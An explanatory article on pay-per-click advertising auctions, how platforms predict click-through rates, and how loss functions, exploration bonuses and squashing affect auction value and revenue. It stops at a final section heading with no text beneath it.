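# Pay-per-click auctions, the prediction of user behaviour, and what recommender systems optimise

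## How clicks are sold and how feeds are ranked

In pay-per-click advertising, an online advertiser pays only when somebody clicks its ad. A search engine that sells ads this way earns nothing from showing an ad that nobody clicks, so it has a reason to predict which ads people will click. Social media and video sites similarly predict how each user will react to each post or video, and use those predictions to decide what goes at the top of the feed. Many people suspect that feeds are ranked this way because of advertising, and that the ranking is why people spend evenings on their phones that they later regret.

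### Terms

An *impression* is one showing of an ad or a piece of content to one user. The *click-through rate*, or CTR, is the probability that the user clicks on it. If 1,000 impressions bring 30 clicks, the observed rate is 3%. In *The Economics of Internet Search*, the economist Hal Varian considered this a good rate for a search ad. Platforms don't know the true rate for the next impression, so they use a *predicted CTR*, an estimate for one user, one item and one context (such as the search term or the time of day). A *bid* is the amount an advertiser offers for a click.

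A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders content for each user, such as the posts in a feed, the row of films on a streaming service or the next video to play. It sorts content by a number called its *ranking objective*. It often calculates this number from predictions of *engagement*, which here means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. This meaning is broader than the everyday sense of interest or absorption, because it includes furious replies and videos that play with nobody watching.

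*User welfare* means how well off users are. Server logs don't record it, and researchers measure it in three ways that can give conflicting results. One is considered preference, which is what people say they want after thinking about it, for example when a survey asks whether a post was worth their time. Another is reported well-being, such as answers to questions about mood, loneliness or satisfaction with life. Economists also use willingness to pay, the money a person would give up to keep a service or would demand before going without it. Someone might ask for $50 to leave a social network for a month because all their friends are on it, and then feel happier during the month away. Willingness to pay and reported well-being would then conflict on whether the network makes that person better off, and it is not obvious which measure to believe.

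### Who bears the risk that nobody responds

Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, point out that no unit of advertising is natural for both advertisers and search engines. Advertisers want customers, so paying per sale would suit them, while search engines want money from each search, so they would rather be paid per impression. Payment per click is a compromise between the two.

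A worked case makes the difference plain. Suppose an advertiser wants 10,000 impressions and can buy them on any of three terms:

- $10 per thousand impressions, the low end of Google's price range in October 2000, according to Internet News' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000)
- $0.35 per click, the average price that Overture Services' *Form 10-K* (2003) gives for the company's search ads
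- $12 per sale, a figure invented so that the three bills come out roughly equal

Varian put the typical share of clickers who buy at about 3% as well, so a good ad would bring 300 clicks and 9 sales. The table gives the advertiser's expected bill in that case and in two worse ones.

| Advertiser pays per | 3% click, 3% of clickers buy | 0.3% click, 3% of clickers buy | 3% click, nobody buys |
|---|---|---|---|
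| thousand impressions | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| click | $105 | $10.50 | $105 |
| sale | $108 | $10.80 | $0 |

With payment per impression, the advertiser carries the whole risk and pays $100 even if nobody notices the ad. With payment per click, the platform loses about nine-tenths of its income if the ad is dull, while the advertiser still bears the risk that visitors leave without buying. With payment per sale, the platform carries both risks, though it has little control over some causes of lost sales, such as the advertiser's prices or a broken checkout page.

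A platform that charges per impression still has a reason to want clicks, because an advertiser who pays $100 and gets only 30 clicks may not come back. But the platform loses that revenue later, when advertisers don't renew their contracts, whereas a platform that charges per click loses revenue the same day.

Edelman and colleagues found all three models in wide use in 2006, with search advertising settled on charging by the click. Alphabet still uses different units for different parts of its advertising business. According to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), "Google Search & other" brought in $224.5 billion of the company's $402.8 billion in revenue in 2025, and Alphabet tracks this business by paid clicks and cost per click. It tracks the Google Network, which places ads on other companies' sites and apps, by impressions and cost per impression.

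### How search engines came to sell clicks

From 1994, websites mostly sold advertising by the impression. Advertisers paid a flat fee to have an ad shown a fixed number of times, typically a thousand. Edelman and colleagues describe a slow trade in which the parties negotiated each contract separately and the minimum purchase was typically a few thousand dollars a month.

GoTo.com, a Californian company that later renamed itself Overture and became part of Yahoo, sold single clicks instead. An advertiser chose a search term and named the price it would pay each time somebody followed its link. The service seems to date from 1998, although Edelman and colleagues give 1997. Overture's annual report lists the company's incorporation in September 1997 and the service's official launch on 1 June 1998, and Internet News' *And Now, a Pay-to-Play Search Directory* covered the announcement in February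 1998. Internet News' *GoTo.com Offers Tools Giving More Control to Advertisers* relayed the company's sales pitch that advertisers could "eliminate the risk of spending money without getting traffic".

GoTo ranked its listings by how much advertisers offered per click. The Los Angeles Times article *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther* describes a search for "golf clubs" that returned 240 results, with a shop that had offered $1.48 a click in first place and one that had offered a cent in 100th. Human editors screened the listings for relevance, but popularity did not raise a listing's rank. The business still grew quickly, from 173 million paid clicks in 1999 to 2.2 billion in 2002, by Overture's count.

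Its weakness was that each advertiser paid what it had bid. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two ad slots, one that draws 200 clicks an hour and one that draws 100, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01, just enough to shut out the $2 advertiser. The $10 advertiser then needs only $2.02 for the top slot. The $4 advertiser responds with $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each other by a cent. At about $3, the $4 advertiser does better by dropping back to $2.01 and taking the second slot, and the cycle can start again. This gave advertisers a strong reason to use bidding software. If only the $10 advertiser had fast software, the search engine might collect little more than $2 a click, because nobody else would gain by bidding higher.

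Google's first self-service ad programme, AdWords, charged by the thousand impressions when it opened in October 2000. Varian credits the Google employees Salar Kamangar and Eric Veach with studying Overture and designing an alternative in the autumn of 2001. Google (2002) announced the result, AdWords Select, on 20 February 2002. Its advertisers would pay only for clicks, though Google continued to sell premium ads by the thousand impressions. AdWords Select differed from Overture's auction in how it set the winner's price and how it ordered the ads.

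### The second-price rule

Suppose a page has room for one ad, and the same three advertisers bid $10, $4 and $2. The highest bidder gets the slot and pays the smallest amount that would still have won, which is $4, give or take a cent.

Under this rule an advertiser's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid low. If the $10 advertiser bids $6, it still wins and pays $4. If it bids $3, it loses the slot and the $6 it would have gained on every click. Bidding high does not help either. The $4 advertiser could win the slot by bidding $11, but it would then pay $10 for clicks worth $4. Each advertiser can do no better than to bid what a click is worth to it, and it does not need to watch its rivals to work that out.

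With several slots on the page, honest bidding is no longer guaranteed to be best. Edelman and colleagues change their example so that the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the next one gets 199. If the $10 advertiser bids honestly, it takes the top slot at $4 a click and gains $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it takes the second slot at $2 a click and gains $1,592 an hour.

Edelman and colleagues report that Google's advertising materials credited its auction to "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". But according to Varian, who worked at Google as well as at Berkeley, Google automatically set the price at the lowest amount that held an advertiser's position to limit the load on its servers. He says advertisers would otherwise have kept checking their positions and lowering their bids to that amount.

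### Ranking by bid, and ranking by bid times clicks

Overture also adopted second-price payment, but it and Yahoo kept ranking ads by bid alone. Google ranked ads by the bid multiplied by a score, which at first was just the estimated click-through rate.

Two advertisers compete for one slot. A luggage shop bids $1.00 a click, and 1% of users would click its ad. A travel agent bids $0.40, and 4% would click. If the search engine ranks by bid alone, the luggage shop wins and pays the travel agent's bid of $0.40 a click. A thousand impressions then bring 10 clicks and $4 in revenue.

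Google's method ranks advertisers by *expected value per impression*, which is the bid multiplied by the predicted click-through rate. The industry quotes this per thousand impressions and calls it eCPM. The luggage shop's eCPM is $10 (10 clicks at $1.00) and the travel agent's is $16 (40 clicks at $0.40), so the travel agent wins. It pays $0.25 a click, the smallest bid that would still have won, because 40 clicks at that price match the luggage shop's $10. The search engine earns $10 per thousand impressions, whereas ranking by bid alone would have earned it $4. A bad prediction of click-through rates can give the slot to the wrong advertiser at the wrong price.

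The example makes Google's method look especially good because users ignore the higher bidder's ad. When the highest bidders also attract the most clicks, both rules can put the ads in the same order. UC Davis' *A Look Back*, in which researchers recall comparing the two rankings, calls the correlation between bids and relevance a crucial factor.

Google also presented the new ranking as a service to users. It said in its announcement that the method "ensures that users see the most relevant ads first", but offered no evidence beyond the click-through rate. Google was thus using the click-through rate both to raise the expected revenue from a page and as a proxy for what users wanted. It later added other factors to the score, including the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the advertiser's web page. Yahoo continued to rank ads by bid alone for a few more years, until February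 2007, when it launched a system that Search Engine Land's *New Panama Ranking System For Yahoo Ads Launches Today* described as weighing bids together with ad quality and other factors.

### From ads to feeds

A social network earns its money from the ads it shows between users' posts, and nobody pays it when a user likes a post. Social media took $117.7 billion of US internet advertising revenue in 2025, or 40% of the total, according to MediaPost's *IAB* (2026), an account of the advertising industry's annual count. An argument linking the pricing of those ads to the order of the posts, and that order to the state of the person looking at them, needs three claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

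Charging advertisers per click gives search engines a financial reason to predict clicks. As Varian (2009) explains in *Online Ad Auctions*, a search engine's expected revenue is the price per click times the expected number of clicks, so it wants to put the ads with the highest expected revenue where people click most. It has to predict clicks to find those ads. Auction theory can establish when better predictions increase revenue, but finding out whether companies invest in prediction for this reason requires looking at their engineering reports and accounts.

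The next claim, about design, is that predicted user behaviour becomes the ranking objective. A company that can predict clicks on ads can predict reactions to anything else on the page, and if it orders the feed by those predictions, people may stay longer and see more ads. Published ranking formulas and internal documents can show whether a company ranks its feed this way, and sometimes why. Pay-per-click is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of ranking. A subscription service with no advertising can rank films by predicted viewing, because subscribers cancel when they find nothing to watch. A network could sell ads by the click and still show friends' posts in the order they arrived.

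The remaining claim is that the objective leaves users better or worse off than they would be with a different ranking. Engagement figures cannot test this, because the dispute is over whether engagement reflects welfare. A company's admission that it ranks by watch time is not enough either, since a system that predicts well what people will watch may simply save them the trouble of looking. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the ranking for some users but not others, then measure welfare in both groups. Such an experiment may show harm, benefit or no measurable difference, but it cannot show that the company chose its ranking because of how ads are priced.

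## Auction theory: what a wrong click prediction costs

A search engine that mispredicts click-through rates may show the wrong ad, which reduces the total value the auction creates, or charge the wrong price for the right ad, which only moves money between the advertiser and the platform.

Two ads compete for one slot, and each advertiser bids what a click is worth to them. The bid for ad A is $2 a click and 3% of users would click it, so an impression of A is worth 6 cents on average. The bid for ad B is $4 but only 1% would click, so an impression of B is worth 4 cents. The platform predicts B's click rate correctly. The table shows the outcome for three predictions of A's rate, with the last three columns in cents per impression.

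| Predicted CTR of A | Winner | Price per click | Platform earns | Advertisers gain | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | B | $3.60 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 3% (correct) | A | $1.33 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5% | A | $0.80 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |

With the correct prediction, A's price per click under the second-price rule is B's 4 cents divided by 3%, or $1.33. If the prediction is 1.8%, A's score is 3.6 cents, so B wins and 2 cents of value are lost. The platform's income falls by only 0.4 cents, and the advertiser behind A bears most of the loss. If the prediction is 5%, A still wins and no value is lost. But A now pays 4 cents divided by 5%, or $0.80 per click, and since only 3% of users click, the platform earns 2.4 cents instead of 4.

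Economists call the total in the last column efficiency or welfare. It includes the gains to advertisers and the platform but not the effects on the people looking at the page.

### The average cost of an error

An ad competes against different rivals in different auctions, so the same prediction error may be harmless in one and costly in another. Hummel and McAfee (2017) worked out the average cost in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*. Suppose an advertiser bids b, the ad's true click-through rate is p and the platform predicts q. Let r be the value per impression of the best rival, and let the density g(r) describe how common each value of r is.

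The platform shows the ad whenever its score, bq, is at least r. The impression is then worth bp, and otherwise it is worth r. The expected total value is therefore

V(q) = ∫[0 to bq] bp·g(r) dr + ∫[bq to ∞] r·g(r) dr

A correct prediction would put the cut-off at bp instead of bq. For rivals below both cut-offs the ad wins either way, and for rivals above both it loses either way, so those auctions cancel out when we subtract. What remains is Hummel and McAfee's Theorem 1:

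V(q) − V(p) = ∫[bp to bq] (bp − r)·g(r) dr

This difference is zero or negative, and its size is the loss. For ad A, a prediction of 1.8% lowers the cut-off from 6 cents to 3.6 cents. The wrong ad wins only when the rival's value is between those two amounts, and each such auction costs 6 cents minus the rival's value.

In the simplest case, every rival value between 0 and 10 cents is equally common. Then 24% of auctions fall in the gap between 3.6 and 6 cents and waste an average of 1.2 cents each, so the loss averaged over all auctions is 0.29 cents. Halving the error would halve both the number of these auctions and the average waste in them, so the loss would fall to a quarter. When rival values are uniform, the loss is therefore proportional to the squared error (q − p)², a standard penalty in statistics, as long as the cut-off stays within their range.

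The platform doesn't know p. Suppose its evidence leaves A equally likely to have a rate of 1% or 5%. Raising q slightly only matters in auctions where the rival is right at the cut-off, and it changes total value by b²(p − q)g(bq) per unit of q. Averaged over the possible values of p, this becomes b²(E[p] − q)g(bq), where E[p] is the expected click-through rate. This is positive while q is below E[p] and negative above it, so the platform does best to predict the expected rate, here 3%. It gains nothing by predicting higher or lower for safety, even when the rivals are bunched on one side.

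By the same expression, huge errors cost little more than moderate ones. In the uniform example, a prediction of 5% gives A a score of 10 cents, which already beats every rival, so A would win the same auctions with a prediction of 20%. In real auctions, rival values are closer to a lognormal distribution, which has a hump and a long tail to the right, according to studies of Yahoo and Baidu that Hummel and McAfee cite. Few rivals have values at either extreme, so the loss levels off for very low predictions as well as very high ones.

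The result assumes that bids reflect what clicks are worth, and that whatever the platform cannot observe about an ad's appeal is unrelated to the rivals. The theorem is stated for one slot, but Hummel and McAfee report that with several slots only the formula's weighting of the rivals changes.

### Why log loss rewards honest probabilities

Platforms usually train click models with *log loss*. If the model predicts a click with probability q, the penalty is −ln q if the user clicks and −ln(1 − q) if not, so a confident prediction that turns out wrong brings a large penalty. The platform can calculate the penalty without knowing the true click rate, because the formula uses only the prediction and whether the user clicked.

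When the true click rate is p and the predicted rate is q, the expected penalty is −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q). It is lowest at q = p, the only point where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Ad A would get about 30 clicks from 1,000 impressions. The total penalty would be 134.7 with a prediction of 3%, 138.1 with 1.8% and 139.6 with 5%.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between prediction and outcome (1 − q after a click, q otherwise), the best prediction for ad A would be zero, since 97% of impressions bring no click. The platform would then give every ordinary ad a score of zero and have no way to choose among them.

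Squared error, log loss and Hummel and McAfee's loss all favour the true click rate when the model can predict it, but they differ in how heavily they penalise wrong predictions. The next table again uses ad A and the uniform rivals, and scales each loss so that the penalty for predicting 5% is 1. For log loss, the table includes only the penalty above the minimum.

| Predicted CTR of A (true rate 3%) | Value lost in the auction | Squared error | Log loss |
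|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| 20% | 1 | 72 | 27 |

Training with log loss therefore favours a model that avoids a few very wrong predictions, even if it does slightly worse in close auctions. This matters only if the model cannot get every prediction right. Hummel and McAfee think it almost certainly can't, because click models have hundreds of millions of variables or more and nobody can specify them all correctly.

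### How little a tailor-made penalty gains

To find out what the mismatch costs, Hummel and McAfee simulated an advertiser with 1,000 possible contexts for its ad and 211 features that might affect clicks, 110 of which did not. In the version that seemed realistic to them, the fitted model missed on average 30 of the 101 features that mattered, and its predictions were off by about a third. They then refitted the model with unlimited data, once with log loss and once with an approximation of their own loss. (The exact loss has flat stretches where a computer that improves a model step by step can get stuck.)

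Their loss function raised total value in all twelve runs, but only by 0.013% on average and never by more than 0.021%. Even when they made the model so inaccurate that its average error exceeded 100%, the gain stayed below 0.14%.

They also tested it on live traffic at AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on other companies' websites. Total value changed by 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56% to 0.61%, and revenue by −0.01%, with an interval from −0.18% to 0.17%. The test could have detected a gain of a percent or so, but detecting one as small as in the simulations would have required over 400 times as much traffic.

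Their rough calculation shows why the gain is so small. If every prediction became 10% more accurate, the winner would change in about 10% of auctions, and each change would be worth about 5%, for a total gain of half a percent. A different loss function instead improves predictions where auctions are close and worsens them elsewhere, so the net gain is perhaps a tenth as large.

So the choice of penalty hardly matters, but the accuracy of the click predictions does. If clicks on Google's search ads are worth at least what advertisers pay for them, half a percent of their value is more than a billion dollars a year.

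The theorem does not imply that the platform would collect this money. In Hummel and McAfee's mildest setting, revenue fell in seven of the twelve runs although total value rose in all of them. A loss function built to maximise revenue would sometimes favour false predictions, and Hummel and McAfee advise against using one.

### Why the right order is not enough

A streaming service that ranks films by the predicted chance of viewing could square all its predictions without changing the order of the films. An auction multiplies each prediction by a bid, so the wrong ad can win even when the predictions are in the right order. Suppose the platform predicts 3% for A and 2% for B. It has correctly predicted that A is more likely to be clicked, but B now scores 8 cents against A's 6 and takes the slot. Even when the scores are in the right order, the price depends on the predicted values, which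 is why A paid $0.80 rather than $1.33 in the first table.

Some errors cancel. If the platform doubles every prediction, to 6% for A and 2% for B, A still wins and still pays $1.33, because the price depends on the ratio of the two predictions. Doubling does change the result when some advertisers pay by the impression. A rival that offers 8 cents an impression should beat A, whose bid is worth 6 cents an impression, but the doubled prediction raises A's score to 12 cents, so A wins. Auctions that mix the two kinds of advertiser are common. Hummel and McAfee describe AdSense bidding for pay-per-click advertisers on an exchange that only accepted bids per impression, so each bid depended on the absolute size of a prediction.

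An auction therefore needs *calibration*, meaning that predicted and observed frequencies agree. For example, 2% of the ads given a 2% chance should be clicked. But calibration alone is not enough. Suppose A and B appear equally often, with true click rates of 3% and 1%. If the platform predicts 2% for both, its predictions are perfectly calibrated, because the average rate is 2%. But B then scores 8 cents and A scores 4, so the platform shows the wrong ad every time. Log loss would reveal the problem, because it is lower for separate predictions of 3% and 1% than for 2% on both.

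Even when click estimates are right on average, the winning ad's estimate tends to be too high. McAfee (2011) calls this the machine learner's curse in *The Design of Advertising Exchanges*. Suppose two ads have the same bid and a true click rate of 3%, and the platform's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 2% or 4%. The ad with the higher estimate wins, so the winner's estimate is 4% in three cases out of four and averages 3.5%. The platform then earns less than it expected. An ad with little data has an unfair advantage over one whose click rate is well known, and over any ad sold by the impression, which needs no click estimate. McAfee proposes lowering each estimate by its expected bias, which depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

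Total value depends only on which ad wins, so one can also train a model directly on the order of the scores. Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization* by comparing ads two at a time. If the model scores B above A, the expected penalty rises by the 2-cent difference in their value, and if it scores A above B, the penalty falls by the same amount. The true values are unknown, so the method uses an ad's bid if the user clicked and zero if not, which is correct on average. They kept log loss as a second component because prices still depend on the predictions.

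Lyu and colleagues object that Hummel and McAfee treat the distribution of rivals as known and fixed, when in a working auction a new click model changes the rivals' scores too. Their method doesn't make this assumption, and on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo it raised total value by 1.2% over log loss. A second version, which replaced the noisy click records with predictions from a model already trained on log loss, gained 1.5%. It did so even though it was slightly worse than plain log loss at telling clicked from unclicked ads.

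These gains are dozens of times larger than those in Hummel and McAfee's simulations, but they come from a much more artificial auction. The Criteo data contain no bids, so Lyu and colleagues made them up, and they treated random batches of ads as if they had competed. The dataset also covers only ads that had won a slot. Hummel and McAfee's live test had real bids and real competition, though it tested a different loss function. A similar live test would be needed to show whether the ranking method can gain a whole percent.

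### Ads that never get a second chance

The analysis so far takes the size of the error as given, but the platform learns an ad's click-through rate only by showing the ad. Suppose A's true rate is 3%. If the platform predicts 5%, A wins, users click 3% of the time and the prediction comes down. If it predicts 1.8%, B wins, and the prediction for A can stay at 1.8% indefinitely because A produces no new data. A little bad luck is enough to cause such an underestimate. An ad with a true rate of 3% should get about 15 clicks in its first 500 impressions, but roughly one time in fifteen it will get 9 or fewer, which is a rate of 1.8% or less.

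*Value of Learning in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Li, Mahdian and McAfee) showed that this also breaks the rule that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction. With a prediction of 1.8%, ad A has to bid more than $2.22 to beat B. It then pays $2.22 per click for clicks worth $2 and loses about 0.7 cents per impression. But once the platform has seen enough clicks to raise its prediction to 3%, A can gain 2 cents per impression for as long as the auction runs.

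In their model neither side knows the true rate, and the best bid is

v + δ·Δ/q

where v is the value of a click, q is the current prediction, Δ is what the advertiser gains from seeing the outcome of one more impression, and δ discounts future gains. It may seem that Δ could be negative, since the platform sees the outcome as well and may raise the price. Li and colleagues prove that it can't be. Whatever the outcome, the advertiser can adjust its bid so that its score is the same as it would have been without the new information, and on average it then does no worse.

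Their remedy is for the platform to add the value of learning to the score itself, so that advertisers need not overbid. A practical version ranks ads by

bid × (q + C·√(q/n))

where n is the number of impressions so far, adjusted for their position on the page, and C sets the strength of the bonus. With C = 1, an ad A that got 9 clicks in 500 impressions receives a bonus of 0.6 percentage points and scores 4.8 cents. An ad B with 100 clicks in 10,000 impressions receives 0.1 points and scores 4.4 cents. A therefore gets another chance, and as its impressions accumulate the bonus shrinks.

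Li and colleagues tested the rule in simulations based on Yahoo's search logs. When only five ads could appear on a page and there was no bonus, the same ads held the slots from early on, and better ads were never shown enough to be identified as better. Adding the bonus raised total value considerably in that case, although a very large bonus could waste impressions on poor ads. Revenue also rose, even in the short term, because less-tested ads tend to be lower on the page and a bonus for them raises the price that advertisers above them pay. The simulations held bids fixed, however, so they do not show how advertisers would respond to the higher prices.

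Six years after that work circulated, McAfee was much less convinced that platforms need to explore on purpose. Hummel and McAfee (2016), in *Machine Learning in an Auction Environment*, point out that an ad's competition varies between auctions. Sometimes an unproven ad faces no strong rival and wins anyway, so the platform learns about it without deliberate exploration.

Hummel and McAfee also show that the value of further learning shrinks fast. After k impressions, the typical error in an estimate is proportional to 1/√k. The chance of picking the wrong ad shrinks at that rate, and so does the loss from picking it, so the expected loss is proportional to 1/k. One more impression reduces the expected loss by 1/k − 1/(k + 1), which is roughly 1/k². Quadrupling the number of impressions would therefore halve the bonus in Li and colleagues' formula but cut Hummel and McAfee's to a sixteenth.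 They estimate that deliberate exploration adds a few hundredths of a percentage point to total value.

The two results differ mostly in whether an ad's rivals change. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the same ads competed repeatedly with the same bids, so an ad that fell behind could stay behind. An advertiser on a popular search term, whose rivals change throughout the day, is closer to Hummel and McAfee's case. On an obscure term with three permanent competitors, ad A might stay behind.

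### What learning does to revenue

Computer scientists often judge a learning method by its *regret*, the difference between what it achieved and what it could have achieved with full knowledge. Feng, Liaw and Zhou (2023), in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, measure regret in revenue. Their benchmark is a second-price auction run by a platform that knows every click-through rate, so charging too little for the right ad counts as regret even though no value is lost.

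Their method resembles the bonus above. For each ad, the platform uses an optimistic estimate, the observed click-through rate plus a margin that shrinks as the ad is shown more often. If advertisers think only about the current auction, regret over T auctions grows no faster than about √T, even if the values of clicks change in the worst possible way. At that rate, a hundred times as many auctions produce ten times the regret, so the average loss per auction falls to a tenth. They also prove that no honest-bidding auction can guarantee slower growth, because it takes a long time to tell the best ads apart when they are nearly tied.

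If the values stay fixed and one ad is clearly best, regret is negative: the platform earns more than it would with perfect knowledge, and the surplus grows in proportion to the number of auctions. In the two-ad example, A wins nearly every time, so the platform rarely shows B and its estimate of B's click rate stays too high. If that estimate is 1.2% instead of 1%, B scores 4.8 cents. A then pays $1.60 a click rather than $1.33, and the platform earns 4.8 cents an impression rather than 4. Feng and colleagues show that the long-run surplus per auction is at least 5% of the gap between the two best ads, or 0.1 cents here. The surplus comes entirely out of A's profit, since the total value of the impression is still 6 cents.

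Advertisers who plan ahead are harder to handle, because they may bid falsely at first to influence what the platform learns. Nikhil Devanur and Sham Kakade had earlier found that when such advertisers' values can change, regret grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of auctions, so a hundred times as many auctions produce about 22 times the regret. When values are fixed and there is a clear winner, Feng and colleagues again get a surplus. Their platform shows each ad in turn for free until one is clearly ahead, then stops updating its estimates so that later bids cannot influence them. This works only if the platform knows in advance that the values won't change. They suggest that shopping ads come close to meeting this condition, since a product's price can stay the same for a long time.

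*Learning in Online Advertising* (Choi and Sayedi, 2018) adds a competitor that considers how the platform's learning will affect it. In their model, a newcomer with an unknown click-through rate bids high at first, sometimes above the value of a click, so that the platform will learn its rate. An established advertiser with a high rate raises its own bid to keep the newcomer off the page, because it could lose a lot if the newcomer's rate also proves high. An established advertiser with a low rate lowers its bid to let the newcomer onto the page, hoping that the newcomer's rate will prove low.

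The platform may earn more or less when it doesn't know the newcomer's click rate. Bidding is often more aggressive, but a strong incumbent may block a newcomer that would have brought in more money. To limit that loss, Choi and Sayedi recommend favouring new advertisers with lower minimum prices, higher scores or free credit. Google was already offering $75 of credit to new advertisers who spent $25. The credit also paid for the impressions Google needed to find out whether users would click.

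## Auction theory: when accurate prediction does not pay

Hummel and McAfee proved that accurate click predictions maximise the total value of an auction. But the platform keeps only part of that value, and a wrong prediction can increase its share.

In the earlier example of ads A and B, A's advertiser bids $2 a click and 3% of users would click, while B's bids $4 and 1% would click, so A scores 6 cents and B scores 4. If the platform predicts 2.5% for A instead of 3%, A scores 5 cents and still wins. But its price rises from $1.33 to $1.60 a click, and the platform earns 4.8 cents per impression instead of 4, at the expense of A's advertiser.

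A lower prediction earns the platform even more, as long as it stays above 2%. Just above that point, A pays almost $2 a click and the platform earns almost 6 cents, but just below it, B wins and the platform earns slightly less than 4 cents.

### What limits deliberate errors

The trick works here because the platform knows what B will score. Suppose instead that the platform must choose its prediction for A in advance, and that A's only rival is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10 cents. Lowering the prediction from 3% to 2.5% then reduces average revenue from 4.2 cents to 4. A pays more when it wins, which adds 0.25 cents on average. But when the rival wins, A's score sets the rival's price, and that price falls from 6 cents to 5, which costs the platform 0.4 cents on average. The platform loses another 0.05 cents on average from the auctions that A loses only because its prediction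 was lowered. In this example, the platform would earn most by predicting slightly too high, at 3.25%.

The platform could also choose its prediction after seeing the bids. It would predict a click rate of a little over 2% for A and collect nearly the full $2 a click. But A's price would then depend on A's own bid, as it did in Overture's early auctions, and A's advertiser would no longer have a reason to bid honestly. The advertiser could cut its bid to $1.34, which still beats B if the platform predicts A's click rate correctly. The platform could then barely lower the prediction without giving the slot to B, and its revenue would fall back to about 4 cents.

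Advertisers can't see the true click rate for each impression, so they may take a while to notice. But they can see what their clicks cost and how much they sell, and an advertiser whose profit falls from 2 cents to 1.2 cents may spend its money elsewhere.

### Squashing

Platforms have openly discussed a milder way to charge popular ads more. They raise the predicted click-through rate to a power below one before multiplying it by the bid:

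score = bid × (predicted CTR)^α

Setting α = 1 gives Google's original ranking, and α = 0 gives Overture's ranking by bid alone. Values in between shrink the advantage of ads with high click rates, and the industry calls this *squashing*. The second-price rule still applies. The table below shows the effects of squashing if the bids for A and B stay fixed. The last two columns are in cents per impression.

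| α | Winner | Price per click | Platform earns | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $1.33 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 0.8 | A | $1.66 | 5.0 | 6 |
| 0.7 | A | $1.85 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | B | $3.46 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0 | B | $2.00 | 2.0 | 4 |

Moderate squashing raises A's price, and too much of it gives the slot to the wrong ad.

In *Revenue Analysis of a Family of Ranking Rules for Keyword Auctions* (2007), Lahaie and Pennock found that, once advertisers have adjusted their bids, the ranking rule's effect on revenue depends on whether the advertisers who value clicks most also have the most popular ads. If they do, the popular ads are at the top under either ranking, so squashing (giving click rates less weight) raises their prices without changing the order much. If the most popular ads belong to the advertisers who value clicks least, ranking by bid times click rate brings in more than ranking by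 bid alone.

Lahaie and Pennock simulated auctions with 13 advertisers and 12 slots, based on Yahoo's data for one search term with over a million searches a month. The correlation between click values and click rates was about 0.4. Ranking by bid alone earned 25% more than ranking by bid times click rate, but it reduced total value by 9% and the expected number of clicks by 17%. They used the number of clicks to measure user experience, presuming that people find ads less of a nuisance if they are inclined to click on them.

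They warned that a search engine which maximises today's revenue may lose advertisers and users later, and suggested capping both losses. With a cap of 5%, the best setting was α = 0.6, which still raised revenue by 11%. A minimum score for all ads raised revenue by at most 8%, and at that setting it cut clicks by 26% because it kept some ads off the page.

Preston McAfee, then Yahoo's chief economist, said the company had used squashing since 2007, according to The Register's *Yahoo! 'handicaps' its search ad auctions* (2010). He compared it to handicapping in sport. An ad with a very high click rate was hard to beat, and squashing made the auction more competitive.

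Lahaie and McAfee's *Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search* shows that squashing can increase total value when click estimates are noisy, so a platform that uses it is not necessarily sacrificing accuracy for money. Suppose a typical ad gets a click from 2% of users, and a new ad gets 20 clicks in its first 500 impressions. Its observed rate is 4%, but some of that is probably luck. If the platform's general knowledge about ads is as informative as 500 impressions, the best estimate is 3%, halfway between the two rates. Squashing makes a similar correction by shrinking the differences between observed rates. In Yahoo's logs for 200 search terms from June 2010, Lahaie and McAfee found that total value could be highest with α well below one, even on popular terms.

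The same α can therefore correct an error or introduce one. If the platform's estimates already allow for luck, further squashing can only misrank ads. An outsider can't tell which is happening without knowing how the platform produced the estimates.

### Weights that maximise revenue

Liu, Chen and Whinston (2010), in *Ex Ante Information and the Design of Keyword Auctions*, modelled an auction in which the platform can weight bids in any way it likes. Ads have either a high or a low expected click rate, and each advertiser knows the value of its own clicks but not of anyone else's. They proved that total value is highest when the weights are proportional to expected click rates. If one group's expected click rate is half the other's, its bids should count half as much, whatever the clicks are worth.

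The weights that maximise revenue do depend on what clicks are worth. One of their examples has a single slot and five advertisers, each equally likely to be in either group. Ads in the popular group always get a click, and ads in the other group get one half the time. Click values are spread evenly between $0 and $1 in the popular group, and between $0 and $z in the other. The best weight for the less popular group is then

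w = 1/(0.6z + 0.8)

compared with 0.5 for maximum total value. If both groups have the same range of values (z = 1), w is 0.71, so the platform should favour the less popular ads. If the range for the less popular group is three times as wide (z = 3), w is 0.38, and it should favour the popular ones even more than their click rates justify.

Advertisers keep part of the value of their clicks as profit, and they keep more when the platform is less certain what those clicks are worth. If values are evenly spread, an advertiser that values a click at v adds 2v − z to expected revenue per click, where z is the top of its range. Suppose one ad is worth $0.90 a click and is clicked half the time it is shown, while a more popular ad is worth $0.45 and is clicked every time. Both create the same value per impression. With z = 1, the first adds 0.5 × (1.80 − 1), or 40 cents, per impression. The second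 adds 0.90 − 1, or minus 10 cents, because letting such a low bidder win forces the platform to accept less from higher bidders. The platform therefore earns more by tilting the auction towards the less popular ad.

### Predictions that are correct but vague

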